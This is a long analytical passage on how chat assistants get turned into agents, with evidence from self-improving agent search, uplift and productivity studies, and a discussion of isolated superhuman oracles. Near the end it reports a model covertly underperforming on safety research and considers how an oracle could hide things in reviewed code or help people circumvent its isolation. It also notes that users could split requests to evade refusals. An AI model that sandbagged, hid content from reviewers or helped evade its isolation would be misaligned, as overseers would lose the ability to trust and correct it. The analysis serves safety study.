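*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system that searches for agents that do act. It starts with one coding agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that can run commands and edit files. In each round, a program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its failures, chooses a feature to add and edits its own code. The program then tests the new version on programming problems.

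Eighty rounds took about two weeks. The share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Many of the changes were mundane, such as letting later agents view part of a file instead of all of it, replace one passage without rewriting the rest, and make several attempts before choosing the best. On SWE-bench, the best agent roughly matched the strongest open-source human design that the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but it remained behind the best commercial ones.

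Two control experiments help to explain the gain. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so improvements in the agents could not improve the editing. In the other, the program kept only the latest working version instead of an archive. Both experiments made less progress than the full method. In a follow-up, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agents could also rewrite the procedure for proposing changes, which they could not alter before. The gains on Polyglot were similar, and the method also worked outside programming, for example at reviewing scientific papers.

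### Comparisons with strong human designs

By 2026 researchers commonly called scaffolds "harnesses", and coding agents had become good enough to study a long record of failures before proposing a new harness. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code the code, scores and full logs of every earlier draft. They tested this approach on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks for which several teams had already built specialised harnesses.

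With Claude Opus 4.6 as the model inside the agent, the resulting scaffold completed 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, a strong scaffold that people had built. Another human design had a reported score of 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from the public code. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the new scaffold scored 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the best reported human design.

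These leads amount to one or two tasks out of 89. The search used the same 89 tasks for practice as for the final score, though the researchers looked for signs that the scaffold had memorised particular tasks. The search also started from Terminus-KIRA and another human design, so the result is better evidence that a model can refine good human work than that it can design an agent without it.

In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) started from deliberately crude scaffolds. They gave five leading models the same limits on testing and hid the final test tasks from them. The table shows results for the best combination overall, Claude Opus 5 working in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The middle column gives the best of five existing scaffolds that the researchers ran unmodified, and the last column is calculated from the gains they report.

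| Test | Starting scaffold | Best existing scaffold | Opus 5's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about business documents | 34% | 73% | 76% |
| Research in a fixed set of documents | 46% | 70% | 76% |
| Command-line tasks | 24% | 61% | 45% |
| Questions for a general assistant | 0% | 51% | 41% |

Opus 5 did slightly better than the existing scaffolds on two tests and much worse on the others. People had built those scaffolds for general use, so a specialist might have done better on the two tests where Opus 5 led.

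The gains depended heavily on the starting scaffold. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the last two tests with better starting scaffolds, the average improvement from the strongest ones was only about one percentage point across all the models and coding agents. *Self-Harness* (2026) fits this pattern. It had three models improve their own scaffolds on three sets of tasks, without help from a stronger model. All nine final scaffolds did better on tasks kept out of the search, but all nine had started from a minimal design.

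Models can therefore turn a poor scaffold into a good one fairly reliably, and sometimes slightly outperform the best that people have made. They are also improving. Ursekar and colleagues tested successive releases from two companies between November 2025 and July 2026, and in every series the latest release did better than the first. Cost is still an obstacle, because scoring each draft requires running an agent through many complete tasks. *HarnessFlow* (2026) uses tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs, to decide which drafts are worth testing.

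### What a scaffold can add to an unchanged model

In all these experiments the model inside the agent stays the same and still makes the agent's decisions, so the search produces a better wrapper agent.

How much a better wrapper, or scaffold, can achieve depends on what was limiting the model. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran each task up to 128 times to distinguish scaffolds that make success more frequent from those that make new successes possible. On a test of predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, a small model with an improved scaffold beat a much larger model with the basic one by 16 percentage points when each had one attempt. With 64 attempts at each case, the larger model solved 60% of cases at least once and the smaller one 56%. The new scaffold had mostly made the small model more consistent on cases it could already solve. With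 it, the small model solved seven cases it had never solved with the old scaffold, but failed to solve four that it had sometimes solved before.

Scaffolds made more difference when the agent had to look things up. One question was who produced the film *Blow Out*. The basic scaffold's second search repeated the question, and in 128 attempts it never found the page about the producer, George Litto. The improved scaffold searched for the name that the first search had returned. It found the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times, which suggests the same model could have answered all along if it had been given the right page.

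On the hardest questions of this kind, though, the small model with its improved scaffold solved at most 73% in 128 attempts, compared with 78% for a larger model with the basic scaffold. So someone who can get advice on scaffolds but only has access to a weak model may end up with an agent that is more reliable but still weak.

A few projects change the model too. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains a small model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, along with its scaffold. It reports text classification results comparable to those of Lee and colleagues, who used a much stronger outside model to write the scaffold.

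### Programs that play without the model

Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a language model write reward functions for training robots. A reward function is a short piece of code that scores behaviour during training. For a walking robot it might be:

```
reward = forward_speed - 0.1 * energy_used
if robot has fallen:  reward = reward - 10
```

A learning algorithm then adjusts a controller, usually a small neural network, by trial and error until its behaviour earns a high score. The finished controller runs without the language model. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) describes Eureka as an evolutionary search, which means that the language model revises the reward functions that have worked best so far. This requires the results of training. *Hyperagents* also tests the design of reward functions for robots, and reports gains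 on tasks that the search had not used.

This method loosens the requirement that all of a stand-alone agent's skill be in the adviser's code. With a reward function and a simulator, the agent can learn skills that the adviser never wrote down and might not have been able to describe. But the user has to supply a realistic simulator and enough computing power. Gwern's argument that the best agents learn by acting applies here too, because the agent learns by acting even though the adviser doesn't.

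Lou and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model write complete game-playing programs instead. In a chess competition, 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, came from illegal moves, so they first had the model write code to check moves. A program tested that code in the game and returned any errors. After an average of 14.5 rounds of revision, the code allowed no illegal moves in any of 145 text-based games. With these checks, Flash won 56% of its games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%.

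The researchers then asked for code that chose every move itself, using only ordinary Python. The search scored a program 0 if it made an illegal move and 0.5 + 0.5*r* otherwise, where *r* is the game's own reward, between 0 and 1. A program that followed the rules but earned no reward therefore scored 0.5, so the search had something to build on before any program had won. They tried this on sixteen one-player games, including the sliding-tile puzzle 2048 and a number-guessing game. The search took an average of about 89 rounds per game.

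| Player | Average reward in sixteen games |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash choosing each move | 0.673 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the move checker | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort | 0.844 |
| Programs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote | 0.870 |

The programs did better than the model that wrote them, and on average slightly better than GPT-5.2, a much stronger model that chose each move itself. They beat GPT-5.2 in three games, lost in five and tied in eight, so their higher average comes from a few games with large differences. Running the programs cost almost nothing, while testing the two versions of GPT-5.2 cost about $640.

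This is the clearest evidence that a model can write a stand-alone agent more capable than itself, at least within a narrow task. The games have fixed rules and clear scores, and each needed its own program. Lou and colleagues did not attempt two-player games this way, because a good program would have to reason about its opponent's strategy. They also compared the programs only with language models, so the result does not show that the model writes better programs than people do. A competent programmer could write a strong player for many of these puzzles.

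### Programming a robot dog

Unlike the experiments on games and scaffolds, Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured uplift, meaning how much access to a model improves people's performance. In August 2025, the company randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers, none with much experience of robots, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, but only one team could use Claude. Both teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller. Next, they had to connect their own computers to the robot's sensors and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to write a program that would make the robot find and fetch the ball on its own.

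The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Most of its advantage came from working out how to connect to the robot. Online sources offered several methods for this, and some of the information was wrong. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest method too early and made progress only after the organisers gave it a hint, so the gap between the teams would have been larger without that help. The team without Claude wrote its steering program faster, but the program was harder to use.

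Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball autonomously. The team with Claude came close, with a robot that could find the ball, walk to it and push it around. The team had trained its detector to look for a green ball, but at first the detector couldn't find it on green artificial grass.

In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) later gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands, but gave no help with the work. The times for Opus 4.7 are averages over three trials.

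| Who did the programming | Four tasks that both teams finished | All five timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Four people without Claude | 361 minutes | not completed |
| Four people with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

Before the original experiment, Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the tasks alone. The model got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, a newer model could work without the team. But it still could not get the ball back to the starting point, because that requires noticing when the ball rolls off course and quickly correcting for it. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball.

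The first experiment had only two small teams, so it gives at best a rough idea of the uplift. The participants also used Claude every day at work, and several found it strange to program without it, so the gap might be smaller for people who had never relied on an assistant. The four people could see what the robot had done and tell Claude. In the follow-up, Claude ran the code itself through Claude Code and received the sensor data directly.

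### Choosing experiments to train other models

A designer can also make a system that runs without it by training a new model. A notice beside the report by Ilie and colleagues describes an Anthropic study in which Claude trained models on its own to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure. Claude improved scores on the target tests for all ten without making the models less capable.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) examined one part of such work, deciding which experiments to run. Its eight tasks included choosing training data, training language models and making models resistant to hostile prompts. The model under test could read the task files and its experiment results, but could not run experiments itself. It described each experiment in words to a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote and ran the code and sent back a report. Twenty-four human experts, at least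 two on each task, worked through the same coding agent without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results.

Every attempt had a budget of 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how long the model and the best expert on each task took to reach the same score. A model that took half as long as the expert was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

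The quality of the final results has grown more slowly, doubling about every fifteen months. So the newest models differ from earlier ones more in how soon they reach a good result than in the quality of their best result. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance, and they rarely repeated an experiment to check. None of the 540 model submissions they classified, and none of the experts' submissions, contained a component new to the research literature.

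The tasks had clear scores and quick results, which much frontier research lacks. They were also chosen in advance, whereas researchers have to decide which problems are worth working on. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gives a less favourable picture of how models judge experiments before seeing results. Six models proposed and ranked 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers, and a separate program then attempted them all. The models' top choices were more likely than random picks to be the experiment that the judges, also AI models, valued most. But there was no clear evidence that they did better than choosing whichever experiment the model had written down first.

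### How much depends on seeing the results

*TasteVal* comes close to testing an adviser whose advice someone else carries out, because Opus 4.8 could only describe experiments and read the reports. Jaffe and Sherburn also let it write and run the code itself. Its efficiency was 0.84 times that of the best experts in the first setup and 0.80 times in the second, a difference well within the margin of error. In this kind of work, losing the ability to run code made little difference to the model's efficiency as long as it got the results back.

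Losing the results would probably do much more harm. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method, which roughly halved the efficiency of two models. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the models still received other results and could build their own tests. In a separate test, models predicted the results of experiments from their descriptions and the scores of earlier experiments. The best models were about halfway in accuracy between guessing that the score would stay the same and making the best prediction that random variation allows. An adviser that could predict results perfectly would not need anyone to run the experiments, but current models are far from that.

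The detail of the feedback can matter too. In a text-classification task, Lee and colleagues varied what Claude Code could see of earlier scaffolds:

| What Claude Code could see | Typical accuracy of its scaffolds | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full logs | 50.0% | 56.7% |

A typical scaffold found with full logs was better than the best one found without them. But in experiments by Ursekar and colleagues, models that spent more of their time reading test output tended to improve scaffolds less. Those models asked for full logs in only 7 of 180 runs, though they could already see which tasks had failed, which may have been enough to find the problem. The two studies' results differ on how much detail a model needs, and neither study tested a model that received no results.

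A person could supply some of this feedback by hand. For a game-playing program like the one Lou and colleagues built, that person would have to run about 89 versions of the code and paste the errors and scores into a chat window, which would be tedious but possible over a few days. In the largest search that Lee and colleagues ran, however, a single test could produce up to ten million tokens (words or parts of words) of logs, the length of dozens of long books. No one could paste all of that into a chat window, and a person who chose which parts to pass on would be doing some of the diagnosis that the model did in the experiment.

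## How easily was the advice-only boundary crossed, and what stood in the way?

Seven things could have stopped users from turning a chat assistant's answers into an agent. The AI companies controlled three of them but made little use of them. The main obstacles were a lack of skill, trouble connecting a program to an account, and cost.

| Possible barrier | Who controlled it | Did it stop anyone? |
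|---|---|---|
| Programming skill | the user | it slowed many beginners and defeated some |
| The assistant's refusal | the AI company | no builder described so far reports it |
| The provider's terms of use | the AI company | no builder described so far reports it |
| An API for the model | the AI company | it left some people with a weaker model in spring 2023 |
| Passwords and money | the user, and the services that issue accounts | connecting to a service was a class of beginners' main difficulty, and cost put off a hobbyist |
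| Computing hardware | the user or an employer | rarely, since the AI company's servers run the model |
| A person to run the code | the user | no, there were always volunteers |

### Refusals and terms of use

Nakajima, Rieger, Huamanchauca and the hydrologist all used a model to write programs that would run unattended, and none of them mentions a refusal. Some assistants may still have refused, since people who were turned down might have had no project to describe. But a request for agent code looks much like any other programming request. A script that backs up files every night also runs unattended, and a weather display calls an API in a loop. An assistant that refused all such programs would be of little use to programmers. To refuse only the dangerous ones, it would have to judge their purpose, which the user need not reveal. The user could also split the request, asking for a function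 that fetches prices in one conversation and a function that places orders in another.

By late 2026, researchers were using agent-building as a test task. *Agent-Native by Design* (2026) had Claude Code and Codex build whole agentic applications in autonomous sessions, with no limit on time or tokens. A build passed if it matched or beat an expert's version on every measure of quality. The experiment would make little sense if the models routinely refused to build agents.

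The only refusal in the early cases was over a goal. ChaosGPT started a second agent, which refused to research weapons, and ChaosGPT continued without it.

OpenAI and Anthropic could have banned agents in their terms of use and closed the accounts of people who built them, but their conduct suggests that neither wanted to. In 2023 OpenAI gave users' programs access to the model behind ChatGPT through its API, then added function calling, which made agents easier to build. Anthropic reports the growth of automated trading on its API as an ordinary usage statistic. Altman said in November 2023 that OpenAI was not yet comfortable with high-level planning, but he was talking about OpenAI's own product. Auto-GPT's users had by then been running planning agents on the company's models for seven months.

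### Access, accounts and money

A wrapper agent's code needs access to the model. In April 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that people without proper access to GPT-4, himself included, had to build their agents on GPT-3.5. The restriction made their agents worse but didn't stop them from building them.

An operator that offers no API is counting on programs being unable to use its chat window. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues that such interfaces can no longer keep programs out, because agents can read a web page, click its buttons and, increasingly, solve the puzzles sites use to detect machines. Using a site this way is slower than using an API, but it works on hundreds of sites. To automate an oracle's chat window like this, someone would first need a working agent, though it could be much weaker than the agent the oracle would then control.

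For beginners, connecting a program to an outside service was often harder than getting the code. In *Feasibility of AI-Assisted Programming for End-User Development* (Weber, 2025), engineering students at a German university built a survey app with an AI assistant. Of the 33 respondents, 31 used ChatGPT. Fifteen reported trouble connecting the app to Google Sheets, where it stored the answers, while only four mentioned faulty code.

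Assistants can help with this step too. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports a test with OAuth, a standard way for a program to get permission to use someone's account. Without GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, 10 of 22 participants produced working code, and they took 62 minutes on average. With Copilot, 20 of 22 succeeded, in an average of 23 minutes. In Project Fetch, the team with Claude also gained most of its advantage from working out how to connect to the robot.

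The assistant cannot supply the password or the money, however, and a wrapper agent costs money for as long as it works. *vibe coder* (Salomons, 2026) describes using Claude to build a dashboard for the author's runs, with quests and collectable items. Salomons wanted the program to generate stories by inserting random words into ready-made sentences. Claude repeatedly suggested that the program call a paid model instead, at about two cents a call. He declined every time, objecting that the cost would add up over the years.

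This falls well short of Armstrong's prediction that a tool's best plan would be to become an agent with the user's goal. The only resemblance is that an adviser recommended using more of a system like itself. The recommended model would have written pieces of a story, without pursuing a goal or choosing actions. Claude may have suggested it simply because a model would produce better stories than a list of random words would. Salomons wondered, half seriously, whether Claude had instructions to sell him more of its services, but acknowledged he couldn't tell. He only had to say no to keep his original plan.

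Hardware was a minor obstacle because the scaffold is ordinary code that runs on any laptop, but employers can restrict what people install. *LearnAI* (2026), an account of a university programme, describes a departmental secretary with a locked-down desktop who learned in two sessions to automate her work using the Copilot assistant in Microsoft Office.

### What assistants added for experienced programmers

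An experienced programmer did not need a chat assistant to learn how to build an agent. Nakajima's first agent already used LangChain, and researchers had published methods such as ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. A scaffold as short as BabyAGI's might take an experienced programmer an afternoon to write, so an assistant could save a few hours at most. An assistant could save more time on larger programs, and several trials have measured these savings.

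METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Builders' estimates of the time they saved, such as the hydrologist's comparison with a team of eight, may therefore be badly wrong.

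METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The estimates in METR (2026) are lower than in the first trial but uncertain:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same people in the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 newcomers in the second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

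METR considers the later data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Other developers declined to take part, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true saving is larger than these figures. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is only weak evidence for this, because the developers in the first trial also believed AI was helping them.

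Company trials have found clearer gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those with an assistant that suggested code as they typed completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points and a likely range of about 6% to 46%. According to MIT Sloan, less experienced developers used the assistant more and gained more from it. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank, where people with an assistant finished Python exercises 42% faster and the least proficient benefited most.

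Faster coding does not lead to an equal increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a moderate rise in new apps across four marketplaces but no rise in total use. It estimates an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, so if AI's work becomes 10% cheaper relative to people's, the ratio of AI to human effort rises by only about 2.5%. Human work therefore still limits how much software gets finished. For an agent, that work includes deciding what it should do, giving it access to accounts, and noticing when it goes wrong.

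### What assistants added for people who don't program

The most informative study of novices is a randomised trial at Boston Consulting Group in March and April 2024. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, gave one group of consultants ChatGPT with GPT-4 and training in how to use it. The other group received training in Google, Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers) and similar resources. Unlike most studies of AI assistance, the trial therefore measures how much AI helps beyond the other resources available.

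The 487 consultants in the analysis each did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes per task. In the coding task, they had to write Python code to clean two datasets and answer questions about them. More than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics. The right answer required ten steps, and the score was the share of steps a person got right. Data scientists at the firm did the same task without AI.

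| Group | Coding score compared with data scientists |
|---|---|
| Consultants with ChatGPT | 14 points lower |
| Consultants with search and Stack Overflow | 63 points lower |

An unattended program usually needs every step to be right, and by that standard the consultants did much worse. Of the people who submitted the coding task, five of the 167 with ChatGPT got a perfect score, and none of the 133 without it did. The researchers had chosen tasks that GPT-4 couldn't solve alone, so simpler programs would probably have gone better. Afterwards, the ChatGPT group did no better than the others on technical questions without the tool, and was worse at judging which problems it could solve. A novice who built an agent this way would probably need the assistant again whenever the agent broke.

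Weber's students come closer to the situation of someone with only a chat window, because they took code from a conversation and saved it as a file. Nine said they had no coding experience, and most of the others had only some. Twenty-four of the 33 reported a working app, and most of those had spent at least two or three hours on it. But there was no comparison group, and the students had seen a finished example before they started. A survey form is also much easier to make than a program that has to choose its next action.

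Technical knowledge still helps people who never look at the code. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, had 100 students build small web apps by describing them to a model. App quality correlated with scores on a computer science test (0.39) and with writing skill (0.29). Squaring these figures gives the share of the differences in quality that each could account for alone, about 15% and 8%.

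Getting started can be a problem too. In *LearnAI*, an education student with no coding background felt "so overwhelmed" by GitHub and a code editor. She later built things independently, but only after more than ten tutoring sessions. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) follows another beginner, who built an app in Romanian without expert help even though the tool made significant mistakes. The paper calls this proof that non-programmers can get the apps they need, but one person's experience is too little evidence for that conclusion.

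Newer tools let beginners produce more code than they understand. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared coding agents with chatbots among 59 computer science students. At first, the agents masked differences in students' background skill, but students who used them understood their code less well and found it harder to extend. Agent users needed fewer prompts than chatbot users for the initial task (5.8 versus 11.6) but more to extend the program (6.8 versus 4.7).

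Professionals have the same trouble. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*. All but one had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards. If such a bug gets into a trading bot or an automated inbox, the program may repeat the mistake many times before anyone notices.

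*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, held in India in August 2026. It randomised 6,806 employees of an IT company, including 2,556 in jobs such as sales and marketing who typically can't code. The registered plan gives every non-coder an AI assistant, because the researchers thought it unfair to make them program without one, and sets their score without AI at zero. The trial can therefore compare how non-coders do with a weaker and a stronger assistant, but it can't show how much they would have managed with a search engine.

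None of these studies had novices build an agent, so any estimate of uplift is indirect. The assistant probably saved experts some time on work they could already do. At least by 2024, it let novices complete most of a short, well-defined program when they would have made almost no progress without it. The ChatGPT of spring 2023 may have helped less, and today's coding agents probably help much more.

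### Two predictions from 2023

Mowshowitz concluded from Auto-GPT that AI safety needed a fallback plan. The first plan, keeping AIs from being agents, works only if people don't wrap them in code that makes them agents, and he wrote that asking people not to do this "didn't go great". The fallback was to let people build agents while the models were weak. Otherwise there could be an "agent overhang", in which models become very capable advisers and someone then turns one into a very capable agent overnight. If people built agents early, the agents would improve gradually, and people would see warnings while they could still correct mistakes.

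Several of his predictions came true. He expected agents to be "overhyped" in the short term and most useful for bounded tasks, which matches what Nakajima found companies buying a year later. He also expected chatbots to start agents in response to people's requests, which ChatGPT could do by July 2025. But he predicted that by the end of 2023 people would have released agents on the internet with no way to shut them down. None of the agents described here fits that prediction, and even someone who ran BabyAGI with a model on a home computer could turn the computer off.

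Mowshowitz also disagreed with the writer Sarah Constantin, who doubted that the financial incentive to solve the hard problems of agency was very strong. He thought real agents would be the next great commercial opportunity, and the products that OpenAI and Anthropic released from late 2024 onwards support his view.

The case for Plan B is harder to assess. Agents did stay weak for a long time, and even in October 2025 the best one rarely finished a freelance project to a professional standard. That gave people more than two years of warning before agents improved rapidly in 2026. But the warning could help only if people acted on it. By 2025 OpenAI had dropped its early limit on planning in its own products, and ChaosGPT doesn't seem to have made companies more reluctant to sell agents. The early start may even have brought strong agents sooner, by showing companies how many people wanted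 them.

His claim that Plan A was hopeless also goes further than the evidence. The people who built agents in 2023 paid for an API and broke no rule by building them. Their behaviour shows that Plan A fails when nobody enforces it, but not what enforcement could achieve.

Seth Herd expected faster progress. His *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a list of ten reasons written in spring 2023, predicted that running a model in a loop would greatly increase its effective intelligence. Nakajima had built BabyAGI quickly, which suggested to Herd that improvements would come easily too. He expected "an internet full of LLM-bots" within a year and found the implications frightening. He also thought it an advantage that such agents take their goals and do their reasoning in English, so people can read what they are doing.

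In a review written around the start of 2025, Herd said that progress had been somewhat slower than he expected, for two main reasons. Models reasoned less well step by step than he had assumed until developers trained them specifically to do so, and agents had trouble reading web pages until they could see them as images. He also said that companies had been more enthusiastic about improving models than about improving agents. He still thought agents would matter greatly and expected progress to speed up.

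Later data support both Herd's correction and his continued confidence. The Decoder reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through the company's public API. Customer service, sales, finance and online shopping each accounted for no more than a few per cent. Agents had become common in programming, well after his one-year deadline, but were still scarce in most other work.

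Herd's explanation also suggests that code alone wasn't enough to make a capable agent. In 2023, a user could get GPT-4 to write an agent loop in a weekend, but asking for more code couldn't improve the model's reasoning or vision. Companies had to train new models to do that.

### Willingness without resistance

Some people will try to turn an adviser into an agent as soon as they can. Fall handed his decisions to GPT-4 the day after its release, and Nakajima published his loop within two weeks. Interest has since spread beyond enthusiasts and programmers. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people who write software by prompting a model, a third of whom were not developers. Small scripts and automations were the most common use, at 62.3%, and 46.3% of the non-developers never coded any other way. The survey covers only people who already build things with AI, so it doesn't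 show how common such people are. Salomons could have put a model inside his program for two cents a call but didn't want to. Very few of Robinhood's customers had opened an account for an agent by September 2026.

But when millions of people have access to an adviser, someone will probably turn it into an agent, even if very few people want to. If one person in 100,000 would do so, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one of *N* people does is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ᴺ. This is above 99.99% for a million users and 0.05% for a team of 50. The public release of ChatGPT was therefore almost certain to produce agents, even if Karnofsky was right that few reasonable people would be tempted. The release is much weaker evidence about an oracle that only a small, carefully chosen group can use, although people who seek access to such a system may be unusually keen to do something with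 it.

Hardly anyone tried to prevent conversion, either. Nakajima didn't have to deceive an employer, get past a guard or risk losing his account, and OpenAI was selling the API he used. Some people who would happily spend a weekend on a project like his would give up if it required any of those things, though others would try harder. In the early cases, the only resistance was OpenAI's limits on access to GPT-4 and the refusal that ChaosGPT met. Both were small, and neither kept an agent from running.

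## What does the record not show about superhuman systems?

The assistants of 2023 were unreliable, yet one of them very likely wrote most of BabyAGI. A superhuman adviser, meaning one that answers better than any person on nearly every subject, would write better code and make fewer mistakes. So if a weak assistant can help people build agents, a superhuman one should do it more easily. Anyone who treats the events since 2023 as evidence about far more capable AI relies on some version of this argument.

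Some people who would prefer AI not to take the form of agents accept the conclusion. Eric Drexler has proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a bounded job. The online discussion *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his warning that in such a world "dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

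But the argument compares only the advisers' abilities, and assumes that the stronger one will be as easy for people to reach and as willing to help as the weaker one. The standard for success also changes. BabyAGI counts as an agent although it could only write lists, whereas people who worry about a superhuman adviser usually have in mind an agent about as capable as the adviser.

### A model that programs can call

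The argument holds almost by definition for a wrapper agent, because a better model makes a better agent with the same code. An adviser that answers every kind of question better than people do would also be better at answering "What should this program do next?"

Setting up Auto-GPT takes little work. The New Atlantis' *Why I Fired My AI Agent* describes getting it to run with a couple of software updates, four copied commands and one line stating the task. The program was free, and its ability came from GPT-4, which it accessed with API keys that OpenAI sold. If those keys had given access to a superhuman model, the same commands would have connected Auto-GPT to it.

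This reasoning applies to an adviser that is superhuman at nearly everything. An adviser superhuman only at proving theorems might still misread a web page or a customer's email. The models of 2023 often gave good single answers but made poor agents, partly because they could not see web pages as images.

### An adviser in isolation

Suppose instead that the adviser runs on a machine with no network connection. Only a few approved people may question it, and reviewers read each answer before anyone uses it. No program can call the adviser, so any agent would have to run without it, and the adviser could contribute to that agent only through the reviewed answers. None of the agents described so far was built this way.

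One obstacle is a limit on the number and length of the answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can transmit only a limited amount of information. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) mentions an extreme version that may only reply yes or no. With *n* replies, people can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities, so twenty replies distinguish about a million. Spelling out BabyAGI's 105 lines would take about 8,400 replies, assuming 40 characters per line and two replies per character.

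People could get more from a few replies by writing the designs themselves. If engineers had 64 candidate designs for an agent and the adviser could tell which was best, six yes-or-no replies would identify it, so the engineers would not have to test all 64. But the adviser could not give them a design that nobody had thought of.

How well reviewing answers protects people depends on whether the reviewers can judge them. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) points out that a person who cannot judge advice may still be better off following it, even when the adviser is probably hostile. For example, if a prize is behind one of ten doors, guessing wins 10% of the time. If an oracle knows the right door and has a 15% chance of being friendly, following its advice wins 15% of the time, even if a hostile oracle would always point to an empty door. A chess player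 in a nearly hopeless position has a similar reason to follow advice that is probably hostile.

Reviewers who believed their organisation was losing a race might approve an agent's design on the same grounds. This would be a mistake if the agent could leave them much worse off than losing would, as a powerful agent might.

Reviewers might also overlook deliberately poor help. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, covertly underperforms on safety research tasks. A superhuman adviser that did the same with requests for agent code would be harder to convert into an agent than its ability suggests. But an adviser that can hide poor work may also be able to hide other things in its code, which would make review a weaker safeguard.

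An isolated adviser might help people get around its isolation. Steve Byrnes suggests that people could ask an oracle how to improve it, then make the changes by hand to build more powerful successors. People might also use similar answers to train a second adviser with no restrictions. Someone with enough computing power could then connect that adviser to a scaffold, which would make a wrapper agent possible again.

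### Differences that weaken or strengthen the inference

| In the cases since 2023 | With an isolated superhuman adviser | Effect on the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents borrowed their ability from a model that stayed available | the agent would have to run without the adviser | weakens it |
| The designs were largely public knowledge | an equally capable stand-alone agent would probably need a new design | weakens it |
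| Users could run the code, see it fail and ask again | they would have few chances to ask again | weakens it, though less for a very accurate adviser |
| Companies sold access | somebody would guard access | weakens it |
| Successes got more publicity than abandoned attempts | the bias is in the existing record | weakens it for sufficiency |
| Assistants made frequent mistakes | the adviser would make far fewer | strengthens it |
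| The first users ran and tested the code by hand | existing coding agents could run and test it | strengthens it |
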